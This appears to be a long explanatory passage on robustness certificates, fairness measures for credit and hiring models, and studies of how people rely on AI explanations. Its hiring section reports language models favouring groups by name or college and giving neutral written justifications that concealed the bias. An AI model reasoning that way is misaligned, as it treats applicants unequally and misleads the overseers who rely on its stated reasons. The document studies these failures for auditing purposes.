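| ImageNet | Total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

A distance of 1 can change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range. Guarantees reduce accuracy a little for handwritten digits but a lot for photographs. Developers have to train most networks with guarantees specially, which lowers their accuracy on ordinary images too. Networks without guarantees classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

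Smoothing does better on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at a distance of 1, with 57% accuracy on ordinary images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a distance of 1.5. These guarantees rely on sampling, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. The slope limit in LipNeXt avoids this risk because it involves no sampling.

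The number of weights is a poor guide to whether verification is practical. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but some of the tasks for the largest one allowed changes to only a single pixel. Developers had deliberately kept two image transformers, whose design is related to that of language models, below 80,000 weights. For another set of tasks, researchers had trained six image classifiers specifically for certification, yet the winning tool failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for one of the networks. LipNeXt reaches 2 billion weights because its design builds in the slope limit, so it does not need the separate verification that an arbitrary network would.

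None of these methods comes close to certifying the bank's language assistant. The competition's text task involved a sentence classifier that has about 4,000 weights and takes 30 numbers as input. Even with unlimited computing power, the bank would have to define mathematically which changes to a loan file are allowed and which summaries are unacceptable.

### Where certificates are useful

Certificates are most useful when a system has few inputs, those inputs have clear limits, and engineers can state exactly what the system must do. One of the competition's networks, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. Other tasks require a proof that a controller for a system described by two to six numbers meets its safety conditions in every state within set limits. Testing only a sample of cases would be a poor substitute here, because it could miss a rare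 but disastrous failure.

Credit models can also meet these conditions. A bank may want to prove that a higher income never raises the estimated risk, a claim about every possible applicant rather than small changes to one application. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking this for a neural network is as hard as certifying robustness, so the same software can do both. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) simplifies the task by using credit models that add up one curve per feature, much like explainable boosting machines.

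*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) reports a proof for a small network trained on German credit data. Whenever the network's confidence was above 0.5, changing only an applicant's gender could not change the decision. The proof took about 10 seconds, and a similar one for age took about 11. The network was 71% accurate, which is barely better than approving every applicant.

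## Evidence that a system treats groups fairly

The proof about gender in the German credit network rules out only one kind of unfairness. Women might still get far fewer loans than men, because the network can use other features on which the two groups differ. Whether that would be unfair depends on how people measure fairness.

### Measures that conflict

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, postcodes can be proxies for race in a city where people of different races tend to live in different districts.

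The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A model has equal error rates if it refuses the same proportion of good applicants and approves the same proportion of bad applicants in each group.

Suppose that 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply for loans. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not:

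| | Over 40 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, but would default | 60 | 120 |
| Approval rate | 78% | 66% |
| Proportion of approved applicants who would repay | 92% | 82% |

The two age groups have equal error rates, but the demographic parity gap is 12 percentage points and the impact ratio is 66/78, or 0.85. The younger applicants whom the model approves are also less likely to repay than the older applicants it approves.

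The bank cannot remove all these differences at once. Let b be the proportion of a group that would repay, r the approval rate among those people, and w the approval rate among everyone else in the group. The group's approval rate is then

rb + w(1 − b)

If r and w are the same for both groups but b differs, the approval rates can be equal only when r = w. Such a model is useless, because it approves bad borrowers as often as good ones. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite the more general result that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no model can combine demographic parity, equal error rates and accurate estimates for each group.

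The measures also need different data. The bank can calculate approval rates as soon as it has made its decisions, if it knows each applicant's group. It can only partly calculate error rates, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

### A faithful explanation of an unequal model

A model can disadvantage women even if an explanation correctly gives sex no weight. Suppose a bank approves everybody who has a mortgage in their own name and refuses everybody else, and that 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have one. The common form of SHAP accurately gives sex a contribution of exactly zero for every applicant, because the model doesn't use it. Yet the bank approves women at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5.

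This problem arose in November 2019 in a public dispute over the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank raised both women's limits within days to match their husbands'.

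The Department looked for disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of a protected attribute, and for disparate impact, in which a neutral policy produces unequal outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Its analysts studied data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York using regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

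The bank could also explain every decision that people had complained about to the Department. The reasons included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, all of which are lawful. The Department still criticised the lack of transparency towards customers.

Cickovic and Serafino describe the Apple Card as a case in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. The Department's analysis is better evidence on that point than the complaints, because it covered far more people and did not depend on who chose to complain. But it compared only women and men with similar characteristics. In the mortgage example, a regression that compared only people with the same mortgage status would show no difference between women and men, even though the bank approved men twice as often. The Department's report gives neither the overall approval rates for women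 and men nor a full list of the characteristics its analysts held constant.

The Department warned that lawful credit data can reflect past discrimination. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, usually don't report repaid loans to credit agencies, but unpaid ones often appear in credit records. Relying on these lenders can therefore damage a person's credit score but usually can't improve it. The Department cited research suggesting that people in communities of colour are more likely to have limited access to mainstream banks. A model trained on these records can reproduce the disadvantage even if it doesn't use race.

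### What explanations add

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven common claims about how explanations can improve fairness, such as by helping people report unfairness, find its sources or reduce it. They found that many of these claims were vague, gave no justification for their idea of fairness, or required more of explanations than the methods could deliver.

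Deck and colleagues argue that low importance for a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity, though some of the articles treated it as a guarantee. A model can still produce unequal outcomes through proxies, as in the mortgage example. It may also need the protected attribute to make outcomes more equal or predictions more accurate. Suppose richer students can afford to retake a university entrance test, which raises their scores without making them better students. A model with data on who could afford a retake can adjust for this, while a model without that data will underestimate students who could not.

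The same problem affects attempts to repair a model. Some researchers use LIME to find out whether a model relies on a protected attribute, then remove that feature and retrain. The new model may rely more on proxies for that attribute.

Attributions are more useful for locating the source of a difference the bank has already measured. The bank can compare the average SHAP contribution of each feature between groups. Suppose the average estimated risk is 6% for women and 4.5% for men. With the same background data for both groups, length of credit history might account for 1.1 percentage points of the difference, income for 0.5 and everything else for −0.1. The bank would then know to examine how it uses credit history. It would still have to decide whether that use was justified, and the breakdown could be misleading if features are correlated.

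European Union (EU) law makes a distinction similar to the one the Department used. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* (El-Sharif, 2022), direct discrimination means treating people less favourably on a prohibited ground, such as sex, while indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in the paper El-Sharif summarises, conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot be the only guarantee of fair outcomes, partly because they can be unstable and only approximate the model, and partly because they are not designed to compare outcomes between groups, which is essential for establishing discrimination under EU law.

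The second reason matters more because better software can make an attribution more stable and faithful, but even a perfect attribution would assign sex a value of zero in the mortgage example.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the tester changes only the protected attribute, or something that signals it, such as a name, and compares the two outputs. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

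If two inputs differ only in a person's name, a different decision can prove that the name mattered in that case, but the tester needs many such pairs to find out whether the model disadvantages one group overall.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models the role of a hiring manager. The two candidates in each of 24,024 pairs had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in acceptance rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

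To check that this was not chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 1.8 to 2.4 points. With only 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2 points in either direction, so a test that small could easily have missed the gap.

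An average gap can also hide differences that favour each group. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs (15%) and favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points overall. These figures imply that it accepted only the Black candidate in about 2,180 pairs and only the white candidate in about 1,460. If it had split these pairs evenly, the average gap would have been zero, but the name would still have decided the result for thousands of candidates.

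*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of instability in summaries of job applications. The researchers had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés, changing only the candidates' names. The facts in the summaries remained largely stable, but the wording of the final sentence, which assessed the candidate's suitability, varied more. In a simulation, these differences made another language model's hiring decisions less consistent but did not systematically favour any group. A bank that tests its loan assistant should therefore report both the average difference between groups and how often a swap changes the summary's judgement. It should also rerun some unchanged files for comparison.

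### Hiring results from 2025 and 2026

In Gao and colleagues' test, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white candidates. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Their evidence about newer models is strong for this task, but they tested only one older model.

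Gaps between groups can be larger under more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with simple hiring prompts that told them to avoid bias, and found little bias. They then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts still told the models to avoid bias. Finding little bias with a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence that a system will be fair when an employer uses it with a much longer prompt.

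Removing names from résumés did not prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models treated candidates from historically Black colleges differently from those from mostly white ones. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites another experiment, in which nine models with public weights picked up demographic information from the text of résumés that contained no identifying details.

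A college can signal prestige as well as race, so this swap alone cannot show which one mattered. To investigate, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts to find the direction in which the models' activations differed between Black and white people, then moved each activation to the midpoint along that direction. This substantially reduced the difference between colleges, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race. Across all their tests, such interventions on race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

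Results also depend on what the model has to produce. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a suitable salary. They tested each model in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. In contrast, the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test mostly favoured women for interviews.

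But the versions differed in more than names and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues made this wording identical on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they detected this effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

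The three experiments used different models, prompts and signals of identity, so they cannot show which of these caused their results to differ. AI companies have also released newer models since. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and for the decision it makes.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

A swap test measures a model's response to the particular signal being swapped. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of race: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation and African American dialect. It used 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for advice about health, salaries or the law. Names usually produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often did.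 For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made favourable answers more likely for Black users and others made them less likely.

A bank that found no difference when it swapped names in loan files would therefore not know how its assistant responds to a letter in dialect. A signal may also fail to convey the group the tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups in a sample of their résumés. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

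The more basic limitation is that a swap does not change proxies for the swapped attribute. In the mortgage example, changing "female" to "male" on an application never changes the decision, because the model uses only the mortgage. The test correctly shows that the model treats otherwise identical applicants alike, but it cannot show how the model affects the women and men who actually apply, because they differ in other ways too.

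Swapping can also miss a difference in how a model weighs the same facts. Suppose a model approves loan applicants who score above 0. It subtracts 3 points for a woman's debts and adds 4 for her income. For a man with the same debts and income, it subtracts 1 and adds 2. Both score 1, so the swap doesn't change the result. If both had 50% more debt, she would score −0.5 and he would score 0.5, and only he would get the loan. Popoola and Sheppard call this unequal reasoning procedural bias. In this example, comparing the attributions would reveal it, as would repeating the swap with different amounts of debt.

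### Counting outcomes

To find out whether groups get different results, an organisation has to count the results for each group. Counting requires neither an explanation of the model nor access to it, and it includes the effects of proxies. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and these audits usually report the impact ratio.

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 16 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the impact ratio is 0.80. This is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as a warning sign. Selecting one person fewer from the smaller group would have lowered the ratio to 0.75, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.85.

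The 95% confidence interval for the smaller group's rate is about

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 100)

or roughly 9% to 23%. Dividing both limits by 20% gives ratios from about 0.44 to 1.16. The data are therefore compatible with a system that selects people from the smaller group less than half as often, and with one that slightly favours them. This calculation treats the larger group's 20% as exact. Another common method, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a range of about 0.50 to 1.27.

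With 1,000 applicants in the smaller group and the same 16% rate, the first method would give a range of 0.69 to 0.91 for the ratio. The employer could then be fairly confident that the groups' rates differed, but not that the true ratio was below 0.80. A small organisation may need to combine several years of decisions to reach that number of applicants, and the system may have changed over that period.

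The ratio also depends on which result the tester counts. If a bank approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the impact ratio for approvals is 0.98, which looks almost perfect. But the bank refuses women twice as often as men, 4% compared with 2%. Reporting the selection rates along with the ratio avoids this confusion.

Equal approval rates across large groups can hide unequal treatment of smaller groups within them. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men among its applicants, and approves only the younger women and the older men. The approval rate is 50% for women, for men, for younger applicants and for older applicants. The bank would have to compare all four smaller groups to see the problem, and the confidence intervals are wider because each group has fewer applicants.

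### A model that predicted cost instead of need

Even large samples and accurate predictions do not help if a model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial system that US health-care organisations used to find patients who needed extra help. Systems of this kind affected millions of people. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The system predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the severity of their illness, and Black patients' care cost less because they had less access to it. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

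Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would still select only the first patient if the cutoff were $8,000. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the real system as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

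Many of the usual tests would have missed this problem. In the example, checking the predictions against actual costs would find no errors for either patient. An accurate attribution might show that past spending raised the score, which is what a designer would expect from a model of future spending. A swap test would find nothing if race was not an input. Small errors in the billing data might hardly change who was selected, so the system could also pass a robustness test.

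Comparing selection rates could have raised suspicion, but it could not have shown whether the system was fair, because groups may differ in how much care they need. The decisive test takes patients to whom the model gave the same score and compares the groups on a separate measure of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. If one group is sicker at the same score, the score does not mean the same thing for both groups. The organisation needs medical data for this test, but not the model's weights.

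An easier safeguard is to question the target before building the model. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that audits record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the chosen measure represented the real goal. A bank should record the same information about its definition of "default". If its staff give some customers an extra month to pay before recording a default, and those customers belong mostly to one group, a model trained on the records will underestimate that group's risk relative to everyone else's.

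### Explanations that fit some groups less well

Explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Researchers tested four popular explanation methods on data from finance, health care, college admissions and the US justice system. They measured how closely the simple model behind an explanation matches the model it is meant to explain, known as fidelity, and found significant differences between groups. More robust training methods reduced the differences in some settings but not all.

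A high average can hide such a difference. Suppose a simple model reproduces 95% of a bank's decisions on 1,000 applicants. It could reproduce 873 of the 900 decisions (97%) for the larger group but only 77 of the 100 for the smaller one. Applicants from the smaller group would then be much more likely to receive reasons that do not match the bank's model. The bank can detect this by calculating fidelity separately for each group, although with 100 people the 77% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

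Accurate explanations can also be more useful to one group than another. Deck and colleagues discuss research on how much people have to change to reverse a refusal. If refused women typically need €6,000 more income to get a loan and refused men need €3,000, the bank's advice is harder for women to follow, even if its approval rates are equal. The bank can measure this by finding the smallest change that would reverse each refusal (the nearest counterfactual) and comparing the average size of that change for women and men.

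### Evidence for each fairness claim

A bank that says its model is fair could mean any of several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The model does not use sex." | The list of inputs and the model itself | Other features may act as proxies |
| "Changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision." | A proof for every applicant; a swap test can refute the claim or estimate how often it fails | Women and men may still get loans at very different rates |
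| "We approve women and men at similar rates." | Counts of decisions, with confidence intervals | The model may make more mistakes about one group |
| "We refuse good borrowers equally often in both groups." | Outcomes for everyone, including people the bank would normally refuse | The bank may have recorded outcomes differently for each group |
| "An estimate of 3% means the same for women and men." | Default rates by group among borrowers with that estimate | Approval rates may differ, and refused applicants are missing from the data |
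| "The model predicts what matters." | A comparison with a separate measure of the real goal | The other measure may be biased too |
| "Our explanations are equally accurate for women and men." | Fidelity calculated for each group | The decisions themselves may be unfair |

If the bank finds a large gap in approval rates, it can test whether its model needs the features that cause the gap. In the mortgage example, the bank could train a second model that replaces those features with each applicant's income and payment record. If the new model predicted defaults just as well and raised women's approval rate from 30% to 45%, the bank would find it hard to justify keeping the old one.

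## How people use the explanations they are given

A loan officer may make the final decision on an application, so measuring how a bank's model treats women and men may not show what applicants will experience. Banks often give officers explanations of the model's output, hoping they will notice when it is wrong. Developers use explanations to look for faults, and applicants read them to find out why the bank refused them. Even a faithful explanation may help none of these people, so researchers test explanations by giving them to some participants and not others.

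### Useful reliance

An officer can go wrong by rejecting a right recommendation or by accepting a wrong one. Useful reliance means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Let q be the proportion of recommendations that are right, a the proportion of those that the officer accepts, and r the proportion of the wrong ones that she rejects. If the only options are to approve or refuse, the proportion of correct final decisions is

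qa + (1 − q)r

Suppose that 90% of the recommendations are right, and that she accepts 95% of those and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. She then makes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5% correct decisions. The bank would get 90% right by accepting every recommendation, so her review slightly lowers accuracy even though she catches four in ten mistakes.

If an explanation persuaded the officer to accept every recommendation, her accuracy would rise to 90%, but she would no longer catch any mistakes. Researchers therefore have to report separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap between the two rates shows how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This officer accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 percentage points.

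### Early experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions.

People who saw the weights of a two-feature model for pricing apartments were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

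The researchers suspected that the weights gave people too much to take in. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights corrected mistakes better when they had first made their own estimates.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, whether they worked alone or with its help, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it more often. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

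In one task, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words behind the answer did not help further, with that group reaching 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The exception was a task with book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong, and most people could spot those mistakes without help.

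Later studies have found at most a small average benefit from explanations. Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who got AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who got AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person given advice with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person given advice alone about 52.5% of the time.

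Even this may be too optimistic. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could have been due to chance. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

### Loan applications and language models

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested explanations in a task similar to the bank's. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Participants got no AI advice, AI advice alone, or AI advice with one of four kinds of explanation. Neither feature attributions nor counterfactuals improved accuracy enough to meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. In a further analysis, people who saw counterfactuals followed the AI more often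 when it was right, although they found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. When it was high, participants' odds of following the AI more than tripled. The interface described the AI as 83% accurate, but it was right in only 63% of the experiment's cases. A bank that shows officers a confidence figure therefore has to check that the figure matches the model's actual accuracy.

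Language models can write explanations in fluent prose, but this has not solved the problem. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable for *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75% of them. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with written explanations for all three. The remaining groups saw either the separate verdicts or an explanation. The acceptance rates for the first two groups show what changed:

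| | Overall advice only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Gap between the two | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The second group made more correct decisions mainly because it accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Its members would have done even better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time. Across all the groups, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change could be due to chance.

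The separate verdicts were more clearly harmful when the advice was wrong, lowering the rate at which people rejected it from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the advice more when they saw the two verdicts agree, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

Similarly, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Participants who saw only the predictions showed some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

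Which explanation format misleads people most may depend on their experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation. People with AI experience did so most often with bar charts, 59.0% of the time.

### Professionals and biased advice

Most of these participants were members of the public, and professionals might be more careful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews studies of clinicians. Of the 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

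Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose one applicant for a loan or a job from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans.

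The interface explained the advice with weights from LIME, such as two plus signs for a male applicant and two minus signs for a female one. The researchers also warned participants that relying on the second model might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed that model's advice as often as the fairer model's, and their review did not prevent discrimination. The fairer model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

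Every participant who received AI advice also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made things better or worse. It does show that professionals can be shown evidence of discrimination and still act on the advice. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

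People may follow biased advice even if they would not discriminate without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview in each of several hiring scenarios. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

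### Measuring human review

EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems, and an organisation may say that a person reviews every decision. But that statement does not show how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the model cannot show this either. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
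|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Share of recommendations rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 |

Officer A removes most of the mistakes, while Officer B nearly doubles them. Real reviewers differ in this way too. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, judges in one trial followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Another study found that only some judges outperformed the recommendations.

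To fill in such a table, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong, but it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a reviewer who is supposed to prevent discrimination may not share the AI provider's idea of fairness, so people may disagree about the right result. It concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

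The bank can avoid part of this problem by planting mistakes in loan files. It could copy 200 closed files, add someone else's missed payments to 100 of them, and mix all 200 into the officers' normal work over several months. The model would then recommend refusing some applicants because of records the bank knows are false. If officers rejected the recommendation in 45 of the altered files and 12 of the unaltered ones, the gap would be 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The planted mistakes should be about as rare as real ones, because officers who expect a mistake in every second file will look harder than usual.

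To find out whether explanations help, the bank could show them to a randomly chosen half of the officers and compare the two gaps. It could also have some officers decide without any recommendation. If those officers refuse 20% of the altered applications and officers with the model refuse 55%, the recommendation probably accounts for the 35-point difference. The result would apply only to mistakes of this kind, because an officer who notices a false payment record may still miss a recommendation that treats women unfairly.

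### When explanations helped reviewers

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* concludes from earlier research that explanations seem to help most when people can use them to check the answer. Suppose the bank's explanation reads "missed payments: +4 points". The officer learns what affected the score, but not whether the record is correct. If the explanation also includes the dates of the two missed payments and a link to the bank statement, she can check the record within a minute.

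In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, though this second correlation was weak (0.26). Neither relationship shows causation, since people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

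Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) report a clearer benefit in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*. They asked 4,302 members of the public to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. The participants had the full text of each report, so they could compare the explanation with it.

Helping people analyse a case can also work better than justifying the AI's answer to them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analysis written by a language model in two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. In one comparison, participants given this analysis agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people who had never seen the recommendations would have by chance. This means the analysis improved participants' own judgement as well as making them trust the AI less.

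Explanations can also help people decide which cases to leave to the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. A loan officer might therefore benefit more from an explanation of where the model is weak than from a separate explanation of every score.

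### Developers looking for faults

Developers can test whether an explanation reveals a fault by deliberately training a model to have one. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to recognise snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause of its answers. After LIME highlighted the parts of the pictures that influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

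This is good evidence that an attribution can expose an obvious fault. But the same students answered before and after seeing the attribution, so some may have noticed the snow because they looked again. Snow is also easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas a credit model may rely on a plausible feature for a bad reason. A fairer test would give developers a mixture of faulty and sound models, show attributions to only half the developers, and count the faults and false alarms in each group.

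Developers often misunderstand SHAP plots. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a study in which many data scientists did not understand what SHAP measures but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. It also cites an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

Some of the confusion comes from how the plots look. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that SHAP's software draws long bars even when every feature contributes only a little. A user who does not check the scale may conclude that all of them matter a great deal. Users of LIME had trouble with the ranges it displayed beside the features, such as an income between two values.

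Researchers make a more serious mistake when they treat an attribution as a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business studies that used SHAP or LIME and gives examples of this mistake. One study recommends choosing features with positive average SHAP values "because they have positive effects" on the outcome.

A SHAP value reflects how a case differs from the average, not what would happen if the feature increased. If a model's risk estimate falls by the same amount for every extra €1,000 of income, income contributes positively for people who earn less than average and negatively for people who earn more. These contributions average zero across all applicants, so a positive average for a smaller group shows only that its members earn less, on average, than applicants as a whole.

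### What applicants understand

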